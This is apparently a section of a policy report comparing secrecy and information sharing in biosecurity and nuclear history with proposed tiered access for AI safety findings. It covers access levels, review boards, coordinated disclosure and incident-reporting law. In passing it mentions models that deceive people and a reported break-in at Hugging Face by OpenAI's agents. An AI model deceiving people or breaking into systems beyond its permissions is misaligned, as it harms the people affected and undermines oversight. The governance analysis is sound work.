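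The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories. Most data would stay open, with restrictions on data that could give a model dangerous abilities, such as predicting which variants of a pathogen would spread more easily. To learn this, a model needs examples that link a pathogen's genetic sequence to its behaviour. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with the co-author Jassi Pannu, estimates that the restrictions would cover about 1% of biological data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, and compares the proposed treatment of data to that of sensitive health records.

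Some evidence suggests that leaving dangerous data out of training works. The developers of Evo and ESM, two families of biological models, excluded material such as the sequences of viruses that infect people. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the models became much worse at dangerous tasks but kept their useful abilities. However, anyone who can download both the model and the missing data may be able to train the knowledge back in, which is a reason to restrict the data as well as the model.

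*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a related plan by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for NTI, an American non-profit, under which access to a biological AI tool would depend on how risky the tool is. A developer can apply such rules to a tool that runs on its own servers, but not to one that people have already downloaded.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but raises the most practical objection to it. In 2021 WHO's smallpox committee noted that scientists had developed COVID-19 tests and vaccines quickly partly because the virus's sequence had been shared worldwide. It also noted that scientists in one country had used the sequence to rebuild the virus in a laboratory before any cases had been reported there. Because they had the sequence, they did not need a sample of the virus.

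Governments could exempt the genetic sequence of any virus that is already spreading from limits on sharing, and restrict only experiments on what makes the virus more dangerous. That would have avoided delaying the COVID-19 response in its first weeks, when laboratories mainly needed the sequence. It would have worked less well once new variants appeared, because health agencies then needed to know which mutations helped the virus spread or evade immunity. The restrictions would therefore need an emergency procedure to give laboratories in many countries access to such findings within days.

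As Axios points out, nobody can recall dangerous data that are already online, so the levels would mainly protect data that scientists have yet to produce or release. Even then, one database with looser rules could expose data that the others restrict, just as it took only one journal to publish the horsepox work. If a database vets its users for security reasons, its data may no longer count as freely shared research under export law, and its managers could need licences to admit foreign scientists. Governments could avoid repeating the problem with the flu papers by writing an exemption for approved databases before any opens.

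### What depends on samples and laboratories

Inspectors can check smallpox research because the authorised stocks are in two known places. They could also visit the large data centres where companies train frontier models, but an AI finding or a copy of a model's weights can be stored on any server. Governments can ban almost everyone from possessing smallpox virus because hardly anyone has a good reason to hold it. A comparable ban on capable AI models would stop much ordinary work, and it would come too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

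Biological findings are also harder to use than many AI findings. Someone who reads a dangerous paper still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which is why DiEuliis and colleagues expected the horsepox paper to be of limited use to some attackers. Someone who reads the record of a successful cyberattack may need only a computer and a similar target. Restrictions on AI findings would therefore have to work better than restrictions on biological ones to give the same protection. The practical barriers in biology may shrink if AI models can guide beginners through laboratory work, and dangerous-capability evaluations try to establish whether they can.

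Virus samples give poorer countries bargaining power that they mostly lack in AI. A country with an outbreak has viruses that nobody else can get, so it can ask for vaccines in exchange for sharing them. An AI version of the pandemic agreement would need another basis for exchange, because most governments have nothing of comparable value to withhold.

The flu papers raised a problem of sharing information more than physical samples. Officials had to decide who abroad could read the two papers, and export laws made selective sharing difficult. AI safety institutes would face the same problem with a dangerous elicitation method. They could at least start with the International Network's ten members as possible recipients, whereas the flu scientists had to ask who in the world should qualify.

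## How the nuclear field separates shared safety knowledge from secrets

Nuclear operators and regulators have exchanged safety information through restricted channels for more than 40 years. This counts against the argument's fifth premise, that restricted sharing cannot replace open sharing. Russian and Ukrainian operators even stayed in the same confidential network after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But most of what operators share would embarrass them if it became public, and would not help anyone build a bomb. Physicists found it much harder to share knowledge that was dangerous in itself.

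### Szilard's campaign against publication

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction might release the energy in atoms. If one neutron striking an atom freed two more, each of those could strike another atom, and so on. Two years later he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists correctly thought the reaction he had in mind would not work, and they found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

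Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. In January 1939, Szilard learned that scientists in Europe had split uranium atoms with neutrons. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each split released. Only two groups were trying to find out, one at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi were working, and one in Paris, led by Frédéric Joliot.

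Szilard and his friends wanted journals to accept papers on the subject but delay printing them, so that authors would still get credit for being first. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The plan was an early form of tiered access, and it nearly worked. Leading British physicists supported it, and a competing laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate. Fermi disliked the plan but agreed to accept the majority's decision, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers.

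Joliot's team replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They thought a bomb was many years away and nuclear power would come first, and they needed to publish early to attract money for work on nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep the pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French team's discovery. Even if everyone kept the pact, the team expected manuscripts circulating in four countries to reach Germany or the Soviet Union.

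The French team's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. On April 22 the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, which began to support uranium research.

Withholding results worked better within the United States the following year. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually persuaded him to keep the result secret. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough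 of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the French and British teams also dismissed carbon, so the secrecy may have held back their work as well as Germany's.

In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter describing the first step towards making plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send every paper on fission to a committee he chaired. The committee released the harmless papers and circulated the rest to a limited group. Within weeks it imposed complete censorship on American fission research, without government involvement.

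By then the German army was defeating France, and some physicists who had opposed secrecy in 1939 now accepted it. Breit's committee was part of the National Academy of Sciences, which gave him a standing that Szilard had lacked. Breit also expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit, and he needed consent only from editors in one country. His success is therefore better evidence that scientists can keep a secret within one country than that they can share one with scientists in other countries.

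### Restricted Data and the cost to Britain

The American government took control of this secrecy during the war and made it permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government, until officials declassify it. Most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

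Officials have found this rule hard to enforce against private citizens. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, which a journalist had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the courts never settled whether the rule could stop a publisher.

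The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most nuclear exchange with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first atomic bombs. Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt had agreed in 1944 to continue the partnership after the war, but Congress did not know about that agreement when it passed the law. Britain had to develop its own atomic bomb, which it tested in 1952, and its own hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1957. The two countries resumed close cooperation under an agreement they signed in July 1958, after Britain had shown that it could build both weapons without American help.

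The secrecy did little to stop the main rival. The Soviet Union had spies in the wartime project and tested its first bomb in 1949, three years before Britain. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging spies, had come to the project with the British team. His case was a good reason to vet British scientists more carefully, but it hardly justified cutting off the whole country.

Restricted Data also covered reactors, so the law kept safety knowledge as well as weapon designs from Britain, an ally. Britain built its first large reactors, at Windscale, with little access to American experience. In 1957 one of them caught fire while its operators were trying to release energy that had built up in the graphite around the fuel. American physicists had identified this build-up during the war. British staff also knew about it by 1957, so the law was not solely to blame, but they had to learn to manage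 the build-up largely by themselves.

### What governments released at Geneva

In August 1955 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Governments had released a large amount of reactor physics for the occasion, including measurements of how uranium and plutonium react with neutrons. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union had each spent years making these measurements in secret, and when scientists compared the figures, they largely agreed.

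At a second Geneva conference in 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union presented their research on controlled fusion, which aims to generate power by joining light atoms. This openness let outsiders check surprising claims. In the late 1960s Soviet physicists reported unusually high temperatures in a doughnut-shaped device called a tokamak, and many Western colleagues doubted the measurements. A British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed them in 1969. Laboratories around the world then began building tokamaks.

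Governments could release this research because they kept weapon designs secret and because readers still needed a reactor, uranium or plutonium to do harm. But the 1955 releases included chemistry for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, and India later used such chemistry to obtain the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. This knowledge had seemed safe to release because few countries had reactors, but it became more dangerous as reactors spread.

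### How operators report their mistakes

Reactor safety information now reaches different groups at different levels of detail:

| Channel | Who sees the information | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale | The public | A severity rating and a short account of the event |
| International Reporting System for Operating Experience | Regulators, operators, manufacturers and researchers in participating countries | Causes, equipment failures and lessons |
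| World Association of Nuclear Operators | Member companies | A shared database of events, and confidential reviews of each plant |

The public scale has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below, with the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents at the top. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) document *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, governments use the scale voluntarily, and nobody should use it to compare the safety of plants or countries. The IAEA, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects civilian nuclear sites, encourages governments to share events rated 2 or above through a website that lists reports from the past 12 months.

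The reporting system gives much more detail. It began as a trial in 1980 among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency now runs it jointly with the IAEA. The original guidelines are in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant Incident Reporting System*. Suppose that engineers find a fault that would have disabled a reactor's emergency cooling. Under those guidelines:

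1. The country's coordinator sends a short description within a month. Near misses count, even if nobody was hurt.
2. A detailed report follows, usually within three months of the event or its discovery. It names the plant and the manufacturer and explains the likely causes and the repairs.
3. The agency's staff forward each report to the other participants within three working days.
4. Participants can ask for more information, and everyone else in the system receives the answer.

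Reports are "restricted" by default, which lets each government pass them on within its country for official purposes. A country can instead mark a report "confidential", so that only people and organisations on an agreed list receive it, and they need the reporting country's permission to pass it on. A country without a nuclear plant can also receive reports if it promises to contribute once it has a reactor. Unlike a small country that wants access to another government's AI findings, it doesn't need anything to trade at the start.

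Many people can still read the "restricted" reports. Bilic Zabric and Zahradka, in *International Reporting System for Operating Experience*, list universities and equipment makers among the users and count 33 participating countries in 2012. The agencies also publish summaries, including a digest of the lessons from 246 reports submitted in 2015–2017, which PreventionWeb describes in *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system*. In autumn 2025, representatives of 23 countries met near Paris and gave more than 20 presentations on recent events, according to the NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025).

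The 246 reports average about 82 a year from more than 400 reactors worldwide, or roughly one for every five reactors. That could mean that serious faults are rare or that countries don't report many of them. The total alone is not enough to tell which, because the guidelines leave governments some judgement about what is significant.

### Whether confidentiality makes operators more candid

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) handles the most awkward information. Operators founded it in 1989, after Chernobyl, so that no plant would run in isolation. World Nuclear News' *In Quotes*, an interview with WANO's then chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, describes the organization's plant reviews. An international team of 15 to 20 people spends two or three weeks at a plant and compares it with the industry's best practice. The team gives the plant a confidential report with recommendations,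 and WANO follows up on them. The reviewers do not check whether the plant obeys national law, which is the regulator's job.

Engkvist says the reviews are confidential so that plants will discuss their weaknesses without publicity at home or interference from regulators. This is plausible, since a manager who expects a frank answer to appear in a newspaper has a reason to say less. However, Engkvist heads a confidential organisation and could be expected to defend its confidentiality.

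The other evidence is weak. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, a WANO representative reports that members had become dramatically more open and were telling one another about more events. But WANO has kept members' information confidential since it began, so confidentiality alone can't explain the change. Pressure after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which led WANO to move towards reviewing plants every four years, may have mattered more.

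Confidential channels have also failed to uncover serious misconduct. In 2002 the Japanese company TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, admitted falsifying safety inspection records over many years, including after WANO was founded. Regulators had learned of the problem from an engineer who had worked for a contractor. Confidentiality may help a company that wants advice, but it adds no reason to report misconduct the company wants to hide.

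Operators also have reason to be honest with one another because an accident at one plant can hurt them all. When Fukushima happened, Engkvist was working for a German-Swedish utility that was about to sign contracts to extend the lives of its German reactors, and the plans changed overnight. Operators in different countries also rarely compete for the same customers, so a plant that describes a faulty pump gives little away to a rival.

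Confidential review keeps a good deal of information from the public. People who live near a plant may learn its rating for an event, but they can't read what the reviewers thought of its management. If a company ignores a warning, other WANO members may know while local voters do not. WANO describes transparency as sharing information within the membership, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). Regulators partly make up for this, because they can inspect a plant and force it to close whether or not they have read the review. Confidential review is easier to defend when a separate public authority has these powers.

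### What inspectors may pass on

IAEA inspectors have to learn secrets to do their work. Under the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, countries without such weapons let the agency check that nobody is diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. The standard inspection agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, protects what inspectors learn in several ways:

- The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs.
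- If a country considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study it at the site without taking a copy away.
- A country can reject a proposed inspector.
- The agency must protect commercial secrets and may not pass on what it learns to other governments, apart from specific information its governing board needs.

Since 1997, many countries have accepted a later agreement that gives inspectors access to more places but also allows "managed access". For example, plant operators can cover a piece of equipment as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check.

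Under these rules, inspectors see the evidence, and other countries learn only whether the agency has found a problem. Governments that distrust one another can accept the result more easily because the inspectors work for an international body. The evidence is harder to keep secret when the agency finds a problem, because its board needs details to decide what to do. The agency's confidential reports on Iran have often reached journalists soon after member states received them.

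### Locks and a joint bomb test

The United States and the Soviet Union also found knowledge they could share about the weapons themselves. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s and wanted the Soviet Union to do the same, because a Soviet officer acting alone could have started a war that killed millions of Americans. It could explain the general idea without revealing detailed designs, which might have shown how to defeat an American lock.

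RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses this case to argue that a country may gain by making its competitor safer. It adds that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. The bare idea of a lock is the opposite of an idea hazard, because it helps make a rival safer and is nearly useless for attacking anyone.

In 1988 the two countries went further and measured each other's nuclear explosions. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it because they could not agree on how to check a test's size. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts how their weapons scientists met in Geneva and agreed to compare methods on two explosions, one in Nevada in August and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September.

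The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX. Scientists lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb and estimated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The other method used distant instruments to measure the tremor, as with an earthquake. These instruments could reveal little about the bomb's design, but the Americans thought the cable was more accurate. Both sides tried both methods and shared the data, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported just before the first explosion.

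After the second test, the American government praised the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of its own method in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). The Soviet Union could judge the method for itself because it had seen the equipment at work. The two countries agreed on how to check tests and ratified the treaty in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together for the first time during the experiment, and they went on to collaborate for years.

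International cooperation on nuclear safety and security depends on politics. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the United States and China began cooperating on nuclear science, power and safety after relations improved in the 1970s. In 2016 they opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), rivalry had ended official cooperation on nuclear security by July 2026, but experts from both countries were still meeting at the centre.

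### Checking a warhead without looking inside

When a country agrees to dismantle some of its warheads, inspectors want to know that the objects it presents are real, but a picture of the inside would reveal the design. One solution is a machine that examines the object and shows only a green or red light. However, the owner might tamper with the electronics to make a fake pass, or the inspectors might do so to record the design.

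In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Inspectors place the object between a neutron beam and a row of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a rough picture of what is inside.

Imagine that a genuine warhead lets 300, 700 and 500 neutrons register at three detectors. Those numbers are secret. Before the inspection, the owner privately exposes the detectors to neutrons until they already hold the missing amounts, 700, 300 and 500. The totals then depend on what the inspectors put in front of them:

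| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded in advance | 700 | 300 | 500 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 300 | 700 | 500 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added by a fake | 400 | 700 | 400 |
| Total for the fake | 1,100 | 1,000 | 900 |

The inspectors see only the totals. Three readings of 1,000 reveal nothing about the warhead, because the beam would give the same readings with no preload and nothing in its way. A fake would change the totals, so the inspectors could detect it.

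Real counts vary by chance. A detector that should read 1,000 will typically be off by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so a reading of 1,100 is suspicious but a reading of 1,020 is not. Longer exposures make a fake easier to distinguish. With ten times as many neutrons, the first detector would read about 10,000, give or take 100, for a genuine warhead and about 11,000 for the fake.

The random variation in the totals must not reveal anything either. If the owner could preload exactly 700 and 300, only the neutrons that came through the warhead would vary. The first detector's total would typically be off by 17 and the second's by 26, and inspectors who tested many warheads could work out the pattern from that difference. Preloading the detectors with a neutron beam solves this, because the preload then varies by chance too, and every total varies by about 32.

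The owner could still cheat by preparing a second set of detectors to suit the fake, with 600, 300 and 600. To guard against this, the inspectors also test a reference warhead that they have good reason to think is genuine, and decide at random which set of detectors goes with which object. With one reference and one fake, there is a 50% chance that each set goes with the object it was prepared for. If not, the genuine warhead produces readings of 900, 1,000 and 1,100, and the fake fails too. The chance of cheating undetected five times in a row, with new detectors each time, is 1 in 32, or about 3%, if every mismatch shows in the readings.

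Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated a warhead owner's chance of cheating successfully when inspectors sometimes miss a mismatch. If nine of ten objects are fake, the single genuine set of detectors has a one in ten chance of going to the reference warhead. If inspectors miss a mismatch 10% of the time, the owner's chance of success is at most 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 19%. The chance of passing two independent tests is under 4%. Cheating also puts the owner's secrets at risk, because uneven detector totals reveal something about the objects.

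The same team tested the method on blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. Its detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics to tamper with. An object identical to the reference gave flat readings, within the expected variation. The detectors clearly exposed three altered objects: one with the pattern reversed, one with an extra steel block and one with a steel block missing. A fourth, with an aluminium block in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. A genuine object would give readings that uneven about 1.3% of the time, and the team recommended a stricter standard or repeated tests for such small differences.

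Both sides would need more than this experiment before they trusted the method. The inspectors need a genuine reference warhead, perhaps one they choose from a missile in service, and must watch it continuously so that nobody swaps it. They also need to check the detectors, for example by taking a random sample home. Each side must measure the beam with its own instrument. The owner must make sure the inspectors can read only the bubble counts, not any other trace the neutrons leave on the equipment.

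The tests must also cover enough angles and neutron energies to catch a fake with the right shape but the wrong material. Philippe and colleagues did not use nuclear material, so their experiment shows that the principle works but not that inspectors could rely on it for a treaty. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) tested another technique, which can distinguish isotopes of the same element.

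### What is different about AI

Near the end of the Second World War, scientists on the bomb project in Chicago tried to warn policymakers that the project's ideas could not stay secret. CERN Courier reports that the scientists thought many countries could make bombs if they had the material, and so wanted international control of it. Governments could risk publishing reactor physics partly because enriched uranium and plutonium remained hard to get. AI has no equivalent material. Governments can try to track the advanced chips that companies need to train a frontier model, but someone with a stolen copy of the model needs far fewer chips to run it.

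The warhead method also shows only that two objects match, and AI inspectors would usually need to know more than that. Checking for a match is easy with AI models, since the two sides can compare short fingerprints computed from their files. But a match doesn't show that a model is safe, because both copies may be equally dangerous. Secure enclaves are closer to what inspectors would need, because they can run an agreed test without revealing the model. Verification of this sort is one of the easier areas for rivals to start cooperating on.

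AI companies would also lose more than reactor operators do by describing their failures to competitors, because a developer that explains why its model deceived people may have to describe how it trained the model. Like the operators, AI companies fear that one company's disaster could bring restrictions on everyone. That fear gives them a reason to warn each other about failures, but a weaker reason to describe the training methods involved.

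AI also changes too quickly for the nuclear timetable. A reactor may run for decades with the same basic design, so a detailed report three months after a fault and a review every four years are still useful. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5, so a report on the older model could have met the three-month deadline and still arrived after the newer one was in use.

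RAND suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and focus on incident reporting and risk-management procedures. Nuclear reactor operators already exchange both, which supports starting with these for AI. However, a useful account of an AI incident may need more technical detail than a government wants a rival to have.

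## Designing tiered access for AI safety research

Restricted sharing can provide some of the benefits that openness brought to climate science. A small group can warn the people who need to act, and its members can repeat one another's tests. But restricted sharing is much worse at catching mistakes, because that takes many readers, and a secret with many readers is likely to leak. The argument's fifth premise, that restricted sharing cannot replace open sharing, is therefore only partly right. Companies and regulators already run several parts of a tiered system, but they have no common rules for deciding who sees what.

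### Four levels of access

A workable programme needs about four levels:

| Level | Who gets access | What belongs there | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Definitions of incidents, general descriptions of threats, scoring methods, scores for released models, reports on how models failed, flaws that someone has fixed, most alignment research | None |
| Researchers | People from any country who register under their own names | Test questions that publication would spoil, edited logs, prompts for less dangerous tests, accounts for studying closed models | Proof of identity and a promise not to pass material on |
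| Institutes | Government testing bodies, such as the ten members of the International Network | Private hacking tasks, full elicitation methods, results for unreleased models | Vetted staff, inspected computers and a record of who opened what |
| Partners | Two or three governments whose staff hold security clearances | Logs of successful attacks on systems in use, intelligence about who is attempting misuse | An agreement between the governments |

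Model weights don't appear at any level, because researchers can study a closed model on the developer's own machines.

Each access level should apply to part of a report rather than to the whole report. Suppose an institute tests a new model's hacking ability. When the developer releases the model, the institute can publish the score and the scoring method. It can give registered researchers a log with the working attack removed, and send its prompts to other institutes so that they can repeat the test. Only the record of the successful attack needs to stay with one or two close partners, and only until someone has fixed the flaw. If the institute restricted the whole report as tightly as that record, almost nobody would see the score.

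Some test results should stay at the institute that produced them. If a test yields complete instructions for making a pathogen, a partner's experts can check the grading at the institute without taking a copy, much as nuclear inspectors review sensitive designs on site.

### Who assigns a level and who can object

The team that made a finding should propose an access level for each part, since it understands the work best. But a company may want to hide a failure, and an optimistic institute may underestimate a danger, so someone else has to check the proposal. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) proposes review boards inside AI companies, with at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would clear most papers after reading the abstract. At the publication rates of the time, the paper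 expected a board to fully review only three to ten decisions.

Researchers would also answer a questionnaire before a major release. They would suppose that the release led to a catastrophe and explain what might have happened. They would also say whether sharing with a few selected researchers would achieve most of the benefit. Reviewers in different countries would need to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. Wasil and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

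Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a member of a board made up of a company's own staff may fear retaliation for opposing something the executives want to publish. The same fear could stop a member from arguing for the release of an embarrassing result. An international board should therefore include reviewers from at least two other institutes. Its members should write down their judgements before comparing them, then decide by majority, with no vetoes.

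The board would have little power over the partner level. No foreign reviewer can declassify an American or British secret, so the government that owns the information will insist on deciding. That government could still promise its partners a written reason and an end date for each restriction.

The team, the developer, any member institute and any outsider who has read the public summary should be able to appeal. The people hearing the appeal should not have taken part in the first decision, and at least one should be a security-cleared scientist from outside government. The organisation that runs the register of researchers should not judge appeals against its own suspensions, as critics complained the virus database GISAID did. The item should stay in its current access tier while an appeal is pending, because the board can't undo a release.

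### When material moves down a level

Wasil and colleagues suggest a way to withhold a finding without denying credit to the researchers who made it. The researchers write a paper, give it a verifiable time stamp and store it in an encrypted private repository, with a short "security statement" explaining why they did not publish. If another team publishes much the same finding, the paper and the statement are released. If nobody does within a set time, the researchers may publish anyway. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century, when he published his law of springs as an anagram to prove that he had found it first.

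The repository deals with one problem that Szilard faced in 1939, when physicists worried about losing credit, but it has limits. Two papers that appear together will probably share the attention, and someone has to judge whether they are similar enough. Wasil and colleagues designed it mainly for discoveries that make AI more capable, and they recognise that it could also slow the release of safety findings. Safety findings need more ways out. The board should move an item down when:

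- someone has fixed the flaw;
- the developer has released the model;
- an open-weight model can do the same thing;
- another team has published the same information;
- six months have passed, unless the board gives a new reason to wait.

A six-month hold on hacking research roughly matches the lead that closed models have over open ones in this area, which Britain's AI Security Institute put at four to seven months. The board should review dangerous pathogen research after six months but not release it automatically, since there may still be no vaccine. When another team publishes part of a finding, the board should release only that part, because pieces that look harmless on their own can be combined into an attack.

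### What the public learns about restricted work

The California law already has a useful rule for redactions. Large developers must publish both their plans for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. They may remove passages to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

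An international programme could require a public summary for every restricted item. The summary should include the model's name, the kind of danger, the main conclusion and how confident the testers are in it. It should also explain what has been left out and why, who repeated the test and when the board will next review the item. For example, a reader might learn that two institutes found a model could carry out a certain kind of attack, that the prompts are restricted because they work on other models, and that the next review is in May.

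Sometimes a skilled attacker would learn where to search from the summary alone, as with HAWK. The board could then withhold the summary for perhaps up to 90 days and store a time-stamped copy, so that everyone could see how long officials had waited once it was published.

### Warning defenders before the public

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, borrow a practice from cybersecurity, where the finder of a flaw usually tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. After interviewing 66 experts, they proposed a similar route for dangerous AI abilities:

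1. A finder, such as a developer, an outside tester or a government institute, reports the ability to a coordinator, preferably inside the government.
2. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and sends it to the agencies and companies that can respond.
3. These defenders confirm the result and start work on countermeasures.
4. The public learns of it after the defenders have had as much time as possible.

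In their main example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The government confirms the result, and the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find and fix flaws in several industries. A year later, an adversary builds an equally capable model, but its attacks on American infrastructure have little effect.

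O'Brien and colleagues point out that this works only while attackers don't know about the ability or can't use a model that has it. For hacking, a full year now looks optimistic, given how quickly open models catch up. O'Brien and colleagues also found that companies and researchers had several reasons not to report at all, and that no agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers such as AI systems that deceive people. A coordinator can't do much with warnings about these dangers if nobody is responsible for acting on them.

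The proposal is for the United States, but other countries could name coordinators too. The coordinators could warn one another to disconnect a certain product, for example, without explaining the attack. Even a country with no access to the institute level could act on such a warning. The American clearinghouse for software flaws, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, could supply some of these warnings if it included foreign coordinators.

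### What operates now

Companies exchange the most detailed material through the Frontier Model Forum. Six firms have taken part so far: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum wants to admit more developers. It also warns that firms would share less if this exchange triggered a legal duty to report. That is a good reason to keep voluntary exchange separate from compulsory reporting, though the argument also serves the firms' interests.

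Competitors who pool information can run into antitrust law. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett considered how a developer that finds a dangerous ability could alert other developers. It could write to them, announce the finding publicly or tell a third party, such as an auditor that tests several companies' models. They think telling a third party might avoid some of the antitrust problems. The auditor's contracts would have to allow it to pass on the warning.

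Regulators also receive confidential reports. Developers that sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) send the office a safety report before they put a model on the European market. They also report serious incidents and publish summaries of their safety reports "as necessary". According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

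The EU AI Office can now demand documents and run its own tests, but that may not be enough. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of these choices, so that companies have to reveal what they chose. Incident reporting also has gaps. Herbosch (2026) finds in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under European law but that future incidents may not be.

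California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and only officials who need the summaries may see them. From January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised yearly report on incidents. It may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law does not list any foreign government as a recipient. European and Californian officials could therefore hold different accounts of the same incident without knowing it.

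*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" in which a small group of American officials and company staff would combine classified intelligence with what companies see in their own models. Nobody has yet built a channel like this between AI companies and intelligence agencies. The centre would start with biological threats. It would write less secret versions of its reports for recipients without clearance and lower the classification of material over time. Companies would get some legal protection, and the government could not use what they shared to punish them.

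Hersman describes two obstacles to any tiered programme. Only American citizens could get the necessary clearances, and many people who work on frontier models are foreign. Export law is also a problem, as it was with the bird flu papers. A company that sends a controlled finding to the wrong person risks fines or prosecution, so saying nothing is safer. Governments would have to write exemptions for registered researchers and foreign institutes before the programme opened.

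Companies may also write some of the rules themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body modelled on the self-regulator for American brokers, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Such a body could usefully standardise tests, but it should not decide which of its founders' failures to make public.

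### How many members to admit

If each member of a group has an independent 2% chance of leaking an item in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* members leaks it that year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 6% for three members and 18% for ten. Over five years, these chances rise to about 26% and 64%. If the board can release the item after six months, the risk of an early leak from ten members is about 10%.

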